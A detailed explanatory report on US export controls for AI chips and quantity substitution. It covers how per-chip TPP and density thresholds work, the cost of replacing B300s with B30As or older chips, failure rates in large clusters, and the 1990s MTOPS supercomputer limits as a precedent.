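# Buying many weaker AI chips in place of export-controlled ones

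## What a per-chip limit measures and how the compute of many chips is added up

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it ships certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly targeting China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Department of Commerce agency in charge, argues in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

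These controls mostly work through per-chip limits, which apply to a chip based on its own specifications, however many a customer buys. A customer who cannot get strong chips can therefore try to reach the same total performance with a larger number of weaker ones, which is called quantity substitution. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, made the H20 for China with a computing speed just below the US limit. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips in one system, the CloudMatrix 384. China's manufacturing limitations keep the 910C weaker than Nvidia's best chips. Both cases raise the question of which totals a per-chip limit constrains and which it only makes more expensive to reach.

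### Why AI work already runs on many chips

An AI accelerator ("chip" for short) is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Its uses include natural language processing and autonomous systems, according to the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025). Most of the computation in these models is the multiplication of large grids of numbers. The basic step is a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Most of these products do not depend on one another, so thousands of small circuits can compute them at the same time.

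One chip is far too slow to train a large model. An Nvidia H100, the company's leading chip of 2022, performs at most about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At full speed, a single H100 would need about 1,600 years for a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations, so developers split the job among many chips. In one common arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works through its own slice of the training data, and the groups then pool their results so that all the copies stay identical. If the model is too big for one chip's memory, developers also put different layers, or parts of a layer, on different chips.

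Serving a finished model to users also takes many chips. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits per parameter. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so storing the parameters alone requires 13 of them.

AI developers already split work across many chips, and a buyer of weaker chips splits it across more. In June 2025 the Colossus fleet of the AI company xAI combined 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the related H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The institute, an American think tank, argues from this practice that per-chip figures have limited strategic relevance, because a buyer can network chips until the cluster reaches the desired performance, provided the chips can be networked in similar configurations. That condition matters because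 more chips mean more traffic between them, which causes large clusters to lose part of their peak speed.

### Total processing performance

US rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in entry 3A090 of the US list of controlled goods, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints in full:

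TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

The formula includes the 2 because data sheets conventionally count one multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies; where two inputs differ in size, the longer one counts. The H100 peaks at 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a chip does not gain TPP merely by doing twice as many operations on numbers half the size.

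TPP is a theoretical maximum, based on the highest rate the manufacturer claims. It does not account for utilisation, the share of that peak that a real workload achieves. If a chip reaches different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Some chips can skip zeros in a grid of numbers, so their makers advertise a "sparse" rate that is often double the ordinary "dense" rate, but only the dense rate enters the formula. The rule adds up the performance of all the processing units on one chip, so a designer cannot get under the limit by dividing a chip internally into several slower units.

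Under a per-chip limit, computing performance is added up within each chip but not across chips. A customer with 1,000 H100s has an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, but the limit applies to each chip's TPP of 15,832, whether the order is for one chip or 100,000.

### Performance density and the thresholds in force

A limit on speed alone would be easy to get round, because a designer could make the chip smaller. US rules therefore also measure performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a designer cannot lower a chip's density by adding dies with older, planar transistors. The Bureau added the test in 2023 to prevent purchases of many small chips that together equal a restricted one, according to Mondaq's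 *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

Entry 3A090 combines the two measures as follows.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, by speed alone | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, by speed and density | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, faster band | 2,400 or more, under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, denser band | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, under 5.92 |

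A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres falls outside both entries unless its TPP reaches 4,800. The latest revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect in November 2026 and appears to leave these thresholds unchanged, since its summary describes only new duties for data centres and chip factories. The list of destinations did change. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the list that replaced a worldwide licence requirement from 2025. It covers China and other specified groups of countries, along with five countries where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be passed on: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

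The H100 is over the line on every count. Its TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold, and with a die of 814 square millimetres its density is about 19. (The Institute for Progress puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the TPP threshold. That fits only the 1,600 figure, which applies in combination with density.)

Under the limits in the table, a data-centre chip with a TPP below 1,600 is uncontrolled at any density. From 1,600 up to 2,400, it is uncontrolled only if its density is below 3.2, and from 2,400 up to 4,800, only if its density is below 1.6. An uncontrolled chip just under 2,400 TPP therefore needs about 750 square millimetres of modern silicon, nearly as much as an H100. The H20 closely fits this description, with a TPP of 2,368 and, on a die of the H100's size, a density of 2.9. Matching a single H100 with chips at a density of 3.2 takes close to 5,000 square millimetres of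 silicon, six times what the H100 itself uses. Chips just under 1,600 TPP don't need this extra silicon, but it takes ten of them to equal an H100, each with its own package, memory and links.

So the density test raises the amount of silicon, or the number of chips, a buyer needs for each unit of compute, but it does not cap the total compute the buyer can assemble.

### Memory bandwidth and interconnect

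Memory bandwidth and interconnect also strongly affect how useful a chip is, but the thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b don't include either. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. AI chips get most of their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory beside the processor in the same package. Interconnect means the links between chips, both within one tightly connected system (scale-up) and between systems (scale-out).

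A January 2026 US rule (Federal Register, 2026) defines both memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. "Total DRAM bandwidth" is the combined rate, in gigabytes per second, between a chip and its memory, whether the memory is in the same package or beside it on the board. "Interconnect bandwidth" is the combined two-way rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, excluding traffic to other chips in the same package. Bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches over the interconnect counts toward only one of the two totals.

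TPP measures a chip's processing speed but not its memory bandwidth, which matters when a language model produces text. For each new word or fragment of a word, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and it does little arithmetic on each one, so its circuits spend much of their time waiting for data. Training processes large batches of text at once and does far more arithmetic per fetch. According to the Institute for Progress, processing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, the running of a finished model.

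The third paragraph of entry 3A090 covers HBM that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package area. It excludes HBM that already shares a package with a processor whose main function is processing, so a finished AI chip passes or fails on its TPP and density, however much memory it has. The paragraph does apply to HBM stacks that a Chinese firm wants to buy for its own processors.

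### Two kinds of quantity substitution

The H20 and the Ascend 910C are both weaker than Nvidia's best, but for different reasons, and US thresholds bear on them very differently.

The H20 is a sub-threshold chip. Nvidia could easily supply China with something faster, but it limited the H20's speed to satisfy the rule. Foreign factories can produce such chips in volume, and a per-chip limit does not cap how many a buyer can acquire. The buyer is limited instead by money, electricity and floor space. The main risk to this strategy is that the government changes the threshold or adds a new requirement, as happened with the H20. By December 2025 it also needed a licence for China, and Washington had approved only limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress.

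US per-chip limits don't restrict the performance of a 910C made in China for a Chinese customer. The chip is never exported, so Huawei wouldn't need a US licence even if it doubled the chip's TPP. US controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM instead limit how many chips Chinese factories can produce, and the Institute for Progress names processor dies and HBM stacks as the two bottlenecks. A Chinese developer can add more 910Cs to a job only until the factories' output runs out, and spending more money can't increase that output in the short run.

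The thresholds apply to Chinese designs only when the designer orders the chips from a factory outside China. The factory must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise in one of a few permitted ways. The November 2026 rule narrowed those ways for designers without US approval, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

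### How many weaker chips equal a strong one

The basic arithmetic is a single division:

chips needed = target total ÷ performance per chip

The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP for certain data centres. The National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed it, as do 334 of Nvidia's later B200s or 223 of the still later B300s. These three chips matter most in the substitution debate. Dividing the total by the per-chip figure is easier than choosing which total and which per-chip figure to use.

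| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 180–192 GB | about 8 TB/s | 1,000–1,200 W |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 270–288 GB | about 8 TB/s | 1,100–1,400 W |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | outside estimates only |

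The TPP figures for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 are approximations from the National Law Review. The 910C's TPP and bandwidth are calculated from the Institute for Progress's comparison, in which the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C. The H20 row uses commonly cited specifications. Ranges are given for chips that Nvidia sells in more than one version.

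Replacing 1,000 H200s takes about 6,700 H20s or 1,320 Ascend 910Cs when the chips are counted by TPP, but 1,200 H20s or 1,500 910Cs when they are counted by memory bandwidth. Chip for chip, a developer who mainly trains models would therefore much prefer the 910C, while one who mainly serves them might well prefer the H20, even though its TPP, the official measure, is about a fifth of the 910C's. Matching the H200s' TPP with H20s also takes more power. At their rated maximum, the 6,700 H20s draw about 2.7 megawatts, compared with 0.7 for the 1,000 H200s.

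The number of weaker chips needed also depends on the number format. The B300's TPP of 54,000 is based on 4-bit arithmetic, which it runs three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits its TPP is 36,000, no better than the B200's. Replacing 1,000 B300s therefore takes about 3,400 H200s by the official measure but only about 2,300 for a developer who works in 8 bits. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no frontier company that took advantage of the 4-bit speed when training large models, so TPP overstated the B300's lead for training as companies then practised it.

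All these counts are minimums, because they assume that weak and strong chips reach the same utilisation. The Institute for Progress doubts that Huawei's chips do. It describes the company's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters, so a buyer who orders 1,320 Ascend 910Cs based on the specifications should expect less compute than 1,000 H200s would deliver.

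## Nvidia's B30A and the cost of building a cluster from half-strength chips

In 2025 Nvidia developed the B30A, a version of its flagship Blackwell chip, the B300, for Chinese customers. The B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, while the B30A would reportedly have had one die and four stacks. That would have given it half the speed, half the memory bandwidth and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market*, half the memory, or 144 GB. The architecture and software would have stayed the same, so a buyer who replaced each B300 with two B30As would have changed little except the number of chips.

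Washington refused to allow the sale of the B30A to China. In August 2025 President Trump had suggested he might accept a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%, and *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’* (Kurtenbach, 2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was discussing a new chip for China with the administration. In early November the White House ruled out Blackwell sales to China for the time being, according to Reuters' *Nvidia cannot sell its most advanced AI chip to China*. Days later, Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) relayed a report that the White House had told other agencies it would not permit the B30A. Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers. Shipping Blackwell chips to China without a licence was still illegal in late November 2026, according to The Straits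 Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, although some had reached a data centre in Shanghai.

The B30A is well above the export-control thresholds. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), an earlier report by the Institute for Progress, puts its TPP at about 30,000, over six times the 4,800 threshold for speed alone and almost 19 times the 1,600 threshold for dense chips. (The estimate implies a TPP of 60,000 for the B300, which is the rating of the version in Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The version in eight-chip servers is rated at 54,000.) The B30A is useful here because it had reported prices and a closely related chip to compare it with, so the cost of substitution can be worked out with few complications.

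### What changes when the number of chips doubles

Matching 8,000 B300s would take 16,000 B30As. At reported prices of about $53,000 per B300 and $22,500 per B30A, the chips alone would cost $424 million for the B300s and $360 million for the B30As.

The saving disappears once the chips go into servers. A typical server holds eight AI chips along with ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and a casing, and those other parts cost about the same whichever AI chip the server uses. IFP had no prices for B30A servers, so it used price ratios from the previous generation, in which an eight-chip H200 server costs about ten times as much as one H200 and an H20 server about 13 times as much as one H20. Applying these ratios to Blackwell gives $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server. The 1,000 B300 servers would cost $530 million and the 2,000 B30A servers $586 million,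 or about 10% more.

Two B30As contain the same number of dies and memory stacks as one B300, so using them in its place doesn't require manufacturers to make more of the scarcest parts. A Chinese buyer who replaces Nvidia chips with older or less dense ones doesn't have that advantage.

IFP assumes that a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, so two B30A servers would use about 0.8 times as much as one B300 server. The ratio again comes from the H200 and H20, whose servers draw 10.2 and 4.2 kilowatts. The comparison is weaker here because Nvidia cut the H20's calculating speed to about a seventh of the H200's, which saves a lot of power, whereas the B30A keeps half the B300's speed. Half the silicon would more likely draw about half the power, and the second server adds its own fans and ordinary processors, so two B30A servers would use about as much power as one B300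 server, or slightly more. Cooling needs would change in line with power use, because nearly all the electricity turns into heat, but the buyer would need floor space for twice as many servers.

The network grows more than any other part of the cluster. Each chip normally has its own network port, and large training clusters often connect the ports in a fat tree, a hierarchy of switches with enough links at each level for any chip to reach any other at full speed. If every switch has k ports, two layers of switches can connect up to k²/2 chips and three layers up to k³/4. With 64-port switches, those limits are 2,048 and 65,536 chips. Doubling the number of chips at least doubles the ports, cables and switches, and at certain sizes it also requires another layer. For example, 2,000 B300s fit in two layers, but 4,000 B30As need three. A full three-layer network uses five switches for every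 64 chips, compared with three in a full two-layer network.

Using more chips also means that data has to travel farther. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spreads across several buildings. A message between chips in different racks of the same zone takes seven times as long as one between chips in the same rack. It takes 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Links between zones also have less capacity per chip than links within a zone.

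The amount of data the chips exchange depends on how the developer divides the model. Suppose one copy fits on 64 B300s. The B30A has half the memory, so a copy needs 128 of them. A cluster with twice as many chips therefore holds the same number of copies, and each chip stores half as many parameters. When D copies pool their results by passing data round a ring, each chip sends 2(D − 1)/D times its share of the data. Each B30A's share is half as large, but there are twice as many chips, so the total traffic between copies stays the same.

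Traffic within each copy of the model can grow when the developer uses more chips. If each layer is split across several chips, every chip needs the combined result before it can start the next layer, so doubling the number of chips roughly doubles the total traffic. The developer can instead put different layers on different chips, which sends less data but leaves chips waiting at the start and end of each batch. With p groups of layers and a batch cut into m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves chips idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. For 64 pieces, going from 8 groups to 16 raises the idle share from 10% to 19%. Developers use more complicated schedules to reduce the waiting.

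Training takes much more memory than storing the parameters. Adam, a common method for adjusting the parameters, needs about six times as much memory as they do, in addition to the memory that holds them, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits therefore needs around 14,000 GB before it processes any text. That takes 49 B300s or 98 B30As. The B30A has as much memory for its speed as the B300, so a developer who buys twice as many chips mainly loses the memory taken by the software and communication buffers that each extra chip must hold.

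### Where the 20% estimate comes from

IFP combines these changes using data on 41 clusters that trained leading models. It takes servers to be 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking hardware 19% and energy 10%, with the cost of the hardware spread over its working life. For a B30A cluster with the same peak speed and memory bandwidth, the calculation is:

0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

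The report's summary rounds the 24% premium to "about 20% more", though it is closer to 25%. Most of the premium comes from networking, which adds 19 percentage points. Servers add seven points, and energy subtracts two.

IFP calls these figures high-level estimates, and several inputs are guesses about a product that never went on sale. The result depends most on the chip's price. IFP often describes the B30A as half the performance for half the price, but the $22,500 in its calculation is only 42% of the B300's price. If the chip cost exactly half, and the other parts of each server cost the same as in a B300 server, the premium would be about 31%. Equal power use would add two percentage points. The premium could also be lower than IFP estimates, because IFP assumes that networking costs the same per chip. A buyer could give each B30A a port of half the speed and keep the cluster's total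 bandwidth. If that held the increase in networking cost to 50%, the premium would fall to about 15%.

IFP argues for strict controls on chip sales to China, and a low premium supports its case. If two weak chips do the work of one strong one for little extra money, selling the weak chips gives away most of what the control is meant to protect. IFP adds that the Chinese government could easily subsidise the difference. No other organisation appears to have published a cost estimate for a B30A cluster, so the 20% figure comes from a single method used by a single advocate. However, IFP's arithmetic is public, and no reasonable change to the inputs would make the premium a serious financial barrier for a large company.

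The calculation leaves out the time a bigger cluster spends stopped. It compares clusters of equal peak performance, and IFP sees little reason for them to achieve very different shares of that peak, since both chips have similar ratios of speed to memory bandwidth. That is a fair argument, but it only covers how well the chips compute while they are running.

### Failures in large clusters

In ordinary synchronous training, all the chips finish one step before any of them starts the next. If one chip fails, the whole job stops and restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. The more parts a cluster has, the more often this happens. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* considers an H100 that fails on average once every 50,000 hours, or about six years. A cluster of 10,000 of these chips would have a failure every five hours, and a cluster of 100,000 every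 half hour.

Meta's experience is close to this rule. When it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That is one every 3.1 hours, or one for every 50,700 hours of chip time. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Small clusters have the same problem less often. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips, and its team kept four spare servers for the 60 in use.

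Network links fail as well as chips. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that, even if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 chips would have its first link failure in less than half an hour. Other faults, such as network congestion, can slow a job for over an hour at a time without stopping it, and one slow connection holds up every chip waiting for its data.

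Developers can recover most of the time lost to faults in clusters of up to about 30,000 chips. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that training on a cluster of thousands of chips was productive 99% of the time. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, Wan and colleagues reached up to 97% over three months. Their system keeps spare servers ready, removes whole groups of suspect machines without waiting to find the exact fault, and saves the model's state at every step, which takes less than 0.9% of the training time. Salpekar and colleagues report similar results at 32,000 chips but much worse results at 100,000.

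| Training job | Number of chips | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| BlueLM | thousands | 99% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | over 90% |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, full restart after each failure | about 100,000 | 44% (calculated) |
| Meta, restart of one group only | about 98,000 | 80% (calculated) |

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes. Each restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training. Restarts take longer in larger clusters because every chip has to reconnect to the others, a step that takes 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

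The failure rate also rises faster than the number of chips. The 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, which is about one every 2.6 hours with eight chips to a server. At the same rate per server, a 100,000-chip job would have one every 50 minutes. The paper estimates one every 18 minutes and doesn't explain the difference.

Meta's solution was to divide 98,000 H100s into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the other 11 carry on. The team tested this at full scale by shutting down one group, and calculated from the result that training would be productive 80% of the time. That estimate is somewhat high, because all the groups in the test stopped for about three minutes at the failure and for another 100 seconds when the repaired group rejoined. Counting both stops gives about 71%. The team later fixed one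 cause of delay and found a solution for another, but had not yet repeated the test.

Replacing B300s with B30As would probably increase the number of failures, but not double it. About 32% of the interruptions in the 32,000-chip job came from the chips' own memory and processor silicon, and a B30A cluster has no more dies or memory stacks than a B300 cluster of equal performance. Another 46% came from parts or events that accompany each server or link, such as connecting devices, storage drives, cables and operating-system faults, and a B30A cluster would have twice as many of these. The remaining 23% were software bugs, timeouts and other problems that might or might not double. If Blackwell servers fail in the same pattern, the B30A cluster would have roughly 45% to 70% more interruptions.

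Splitting each layer of a model across a tightly linked group of chips also makes a cluster more vulnerable to faults, because one broken chip can put the whole group out of use. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates a cluster of 32,000 chips in which more than 0.1% are broken most of the time. If the groups have 64 chips each, 32 broken chips can disable 32 groups and reduce the usable share of the cluster to 94%. A buyer who uses larger groups to make up for weaker chips loses more of the cluster to each fault.

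Even so, failures don't set a hard limit on cluster size. Epoch AI argues that developers could train on millions of chips if they kept checkpoints in the chips' own memory, which is much faster to save to and load from than remote storage. Meta's result supports this, because a software change nearly doubled the productive time on the same hardware. Buyers of weaker chips need such software at a lower total performance than buyers of strong ones, because they need more chips to reach the same performance.

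### Effective compute

The useful performance of a cluster is:

effective compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that the cluster reaches while running, multiplied by the share of the time that it is running.

Measurements suggest that speed per chip while a cluster is running falls only modestly as clusters grow. The BlueLM report describes training that kept more than 95% of the ideal speed-up on a thousand chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a ByteDance system that reached 55% of peak on 12,288 chips. Salpekar and colleagues measured about 450 trillion operations a second per H100 on 98,000 chips, or 45% of the chip's 16-bit peak. The models and hardware differed, so cluster size alone may not explain the gap between 55% and 45%.

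A cluster of 100,000 B30As has the same peak performance as one of 50,000 B300s, because at 8-bit precision a B300 performs 4,500 trillion operations a second and a B30A performs half as many. The table shows how long each cluster would take to perform 10²⁷ operations, assuming that both reach 40% of their peak while running and that Meta's failure and restart times apply. It also assumes the harsher case, in which doubling the number of chips doubles the failures.

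| | 50,000 B300s | 100,000 B30As |
|---|---|---|
| Peak operations a second | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 2.25 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations a second while running | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time between failures | 36 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Full restarts: share of time running | 72% | 44% |
| Full restarts: length of the job | 178 days | 289 days |
| Group restarts: share of time running | 90% | 80% |
| Group restarts: length of the job | 143 days | 161 days |

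With group restarts, the B30A cluster takes about 12% longer. Combined with IFP's 24% cost increase, that makes the completed job about 40% more expensive. With full restarts, the B30A cluster takes 62% longer and the job costs about twice as much. The 20% estimate is therefore too low for the largest clusters, and how much too low depends mostly on the developer's software.

Smaller clusters need almost no correction for failures. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 1,000 B30As would fail about every 30 hours, and a ten-minute restart after each failure would waste less than 1% of the cluster's time.

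### When the loss grows

Substituting B30As for B300s adds little cost because the B30A keeps the B300's architecture, and its speed, memory and memory bandwidth are all reduced in the same proportion. Substitution costs more with older chips. In its December 2025 report, the Institute for Progress applied the same method to clusters of H200s and older Nvidia chips, using rental prices in place of purchase prices, and estimated that training on H200s would cost around 50% more. The table applies the institute's published inputs to each chip. It uses 8-bit speeds for the B300 and H200 and 16-bit speeds for the A100 and V100, as the institute did for those two. Each figure is a multiple of the value for a B300 cluster with the same peak speed.

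| Chip | Number of chips | Servers | Network | Energy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B30A | 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.24 |
| H200 | 2.25 | 1.2 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| A100 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| V100 | 36 | 3.3 | 36 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

The V100 is the only chip in the table that a Chinese company could buy without a US licence. Matching a B300 cluster with V100s would cost ten times as much, with about two-thirds of the money going to networking. That share is probably too high, since the institute assumes the same networking cost for every chip, and a slow chip can use a slower, cheaper connection. But the energy cost also rises more than eightfold, because chips made with older manufacturing processes do less work per unit of electricity. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has the same problem.

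The loss is greater when the weaker chip falls further behind in memory than in speed. A trillion-parameter model needs 14,000 GB of memory, which takes 175 H100s or 49 B300s. That is 3.6 times as many H100s, although a B300 is only 2.3 times as fast at 8 bits. The developer therefore has to split the model into more pieces than the difference in speed alone would require, and the pieces must exchange more data.

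Slow links between chips matter most when a finished model has to answer quickly. Nvidia's fast link for chips in the same system, NVLink, connects 72 Blackwell chips but only eight H200s. Many large models divide their parameters among "experts" on different chips and send each fragment of text to a few of them, which creates constant traffic between chips. Nvidia reported that in one demanding task of this kind, H200 utilisation fell by a factor of 3.5 when the job spread from eight chips to 64 over slower links. Industry specialists told the Institute for Progress that large models of this type, at normal commercial speeds, would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much to run on H200s in groups of eight as on Blackwell. Most training jobs, smaller models and services that can tolerate slower replies don't need large NVLink groups. For many of those uses, the institute finds the H200 nearly as cost-effective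 as Blackwell.

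## Two earlier attempts to stop buyers combining weaker machines

US officials faced quantity substitution long before they regulated AI chips. In the 1990s a company needed a licence to sell one very fast computer to China or Russia, but it could generally sell slower ones without a licence, and engineers were learning to make slower computers work together as one machine. The government eventually raised its limits to allow for this. When it began to control AI chips in 2022, it tried a test based on the links between chips, and a year later it replaced that test with one based on performance density.

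### The computer limits of the 1990s

From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Like TPP, MTOPS is a peak figure calculated from the hardware's design, so it doesn't measure how fast a machine runs a real program. The export limit applied to each machine separately.

*Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the export control system for computers in force from January 1996. Officials sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could ship computers of any speed to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. The rules essentially prohibited exports of fast computers to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya. China, Russia, India and Israel were among the 50 countries in tier 3, where a civilian customer could buy a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence.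 The limit for military customers was 2,000 MTOPS.

The figure of 7,000 also appears in *Building on the Basics*, a study commissioned by the Defense and Commerce departments and written by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995). They wanted a limit that officials could enforce, so they looked for the level of performance below which computers were too widespread to control, and compared it with what the US government's own applications needed. According to a 1998 GAO report, they concluded that controlling machines below 7,000 MTOPS would cost government and industry too much and would become less and less effective. They also warned that clustering, or linking separate computers to share one job, was making high performance harder to control anywhere in the world.

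In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer examined whether the premises of the controls still held. These were that some important security problems require fast computers, that some countries of concern have the skills to use them, and that fast computers have features that let a government control them. Clustering threatens the last premise because a cluster is made of ordinary computers and network parts that anyone can buy.

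### What clusters could do by 2000

In May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisers reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure in February 2000. Six months later the President raised the tier 3 limit to 28,000 MTOPS, still about 40% of what a cluster could reach.

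A buyer could pass the limit with only a few machines. The industry expected to sell a four-processor computer rated at about 24,000 MTOPS by autumn 2000. Three of them would total 72,000 MTOPS, and none would have needed a licence. GAO cautioned that adding ratings this way overstates what a cluster can do, because it leaves out the time the computers spend distributing tasks and exchanging results. Aggregate TPP overstates a cluster's capability for the same reason.

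Livermore's analysis found that clusters of ordinary parts performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and that linking the machines added 10% to 30% to their cost. (The estimated premium for a cluster of B30As, 24%, is in the same range, although it measures something slightly different.) The necessary software was widely available, and universities around the world taught students to program clusters. The laboratory warned that ignoring clusters leads to "a false sense of security".

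Running a cluster was harder than building one. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that someone had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between computers, disks and archives. American users paid the computer's manufacturer for software to do this. Without it, staff had to do the work by hand. This was less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap. One Indian computing centre on the US list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes was already advertising its clusters.

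Some work still required a single fast machine, either because programmers couldn't divide the problem into parts or because, as with some battlefield calculations, the answer was needed immediately. A Defense Department official wanted to keep controls on traditional supercomputers for this reason, and industry experts estimated that around 300 of those machines were sold each year. For such problems, a limit on each machine's performance could still work, however many weaker computers a country bought. Such a limit offers much less protection in AI because developers already divide training runs among thousands of chips.

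GAO collected 12 ideas for repairing the controls. One was to control the network equipment that links computers. Officials and industry representatives thought that would be extremely difficult, because factories in many countries made the equipment and sold it cheaply. Another was to rate a computer by the performance it could reach with all its processor slots filled, but the customer could still link several such computers after delivery. None of the 12 ideas would have limited how many uncontrolled computers one customer could buy. Congress had asked the Defense Department to assess the combined effect of licensed exports of sensitive technology, but that assessment did not have to cover the unlicensed computers that people were clustering.

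### What replaced MTOPS

The government's first response was to keep raising the limit.

| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| Mid-2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The 2001 increase put the limit above the 70,000 MTOPS that clusters had reached, and the Commerce Department cited clustering as one reason for it. In 2002 the Bush administration again cited clusters, along with new computers that used 32 Intel processors, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of such changes. The limit had risen 27-fold in six years. Faster ordinary processors explain much of the rise, but clustering also left officials with little reason to refuse a licence for one machine when the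 customer could match it by combining weaker ones.

MTOPS itself also needed replacing because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. By 1997 experts had found that delivered performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. In 2004 the Commerce Department's advisers agreed on a simpler measure called Adjusted Peak Performance, according to a later GAO update. This measure multiplies each processor's peak 64-bit calculating rate by 0.9 for a vector processor (the type in traditional supercomputers) or 0.3 for any other type, then adds up the results for the whole computer.

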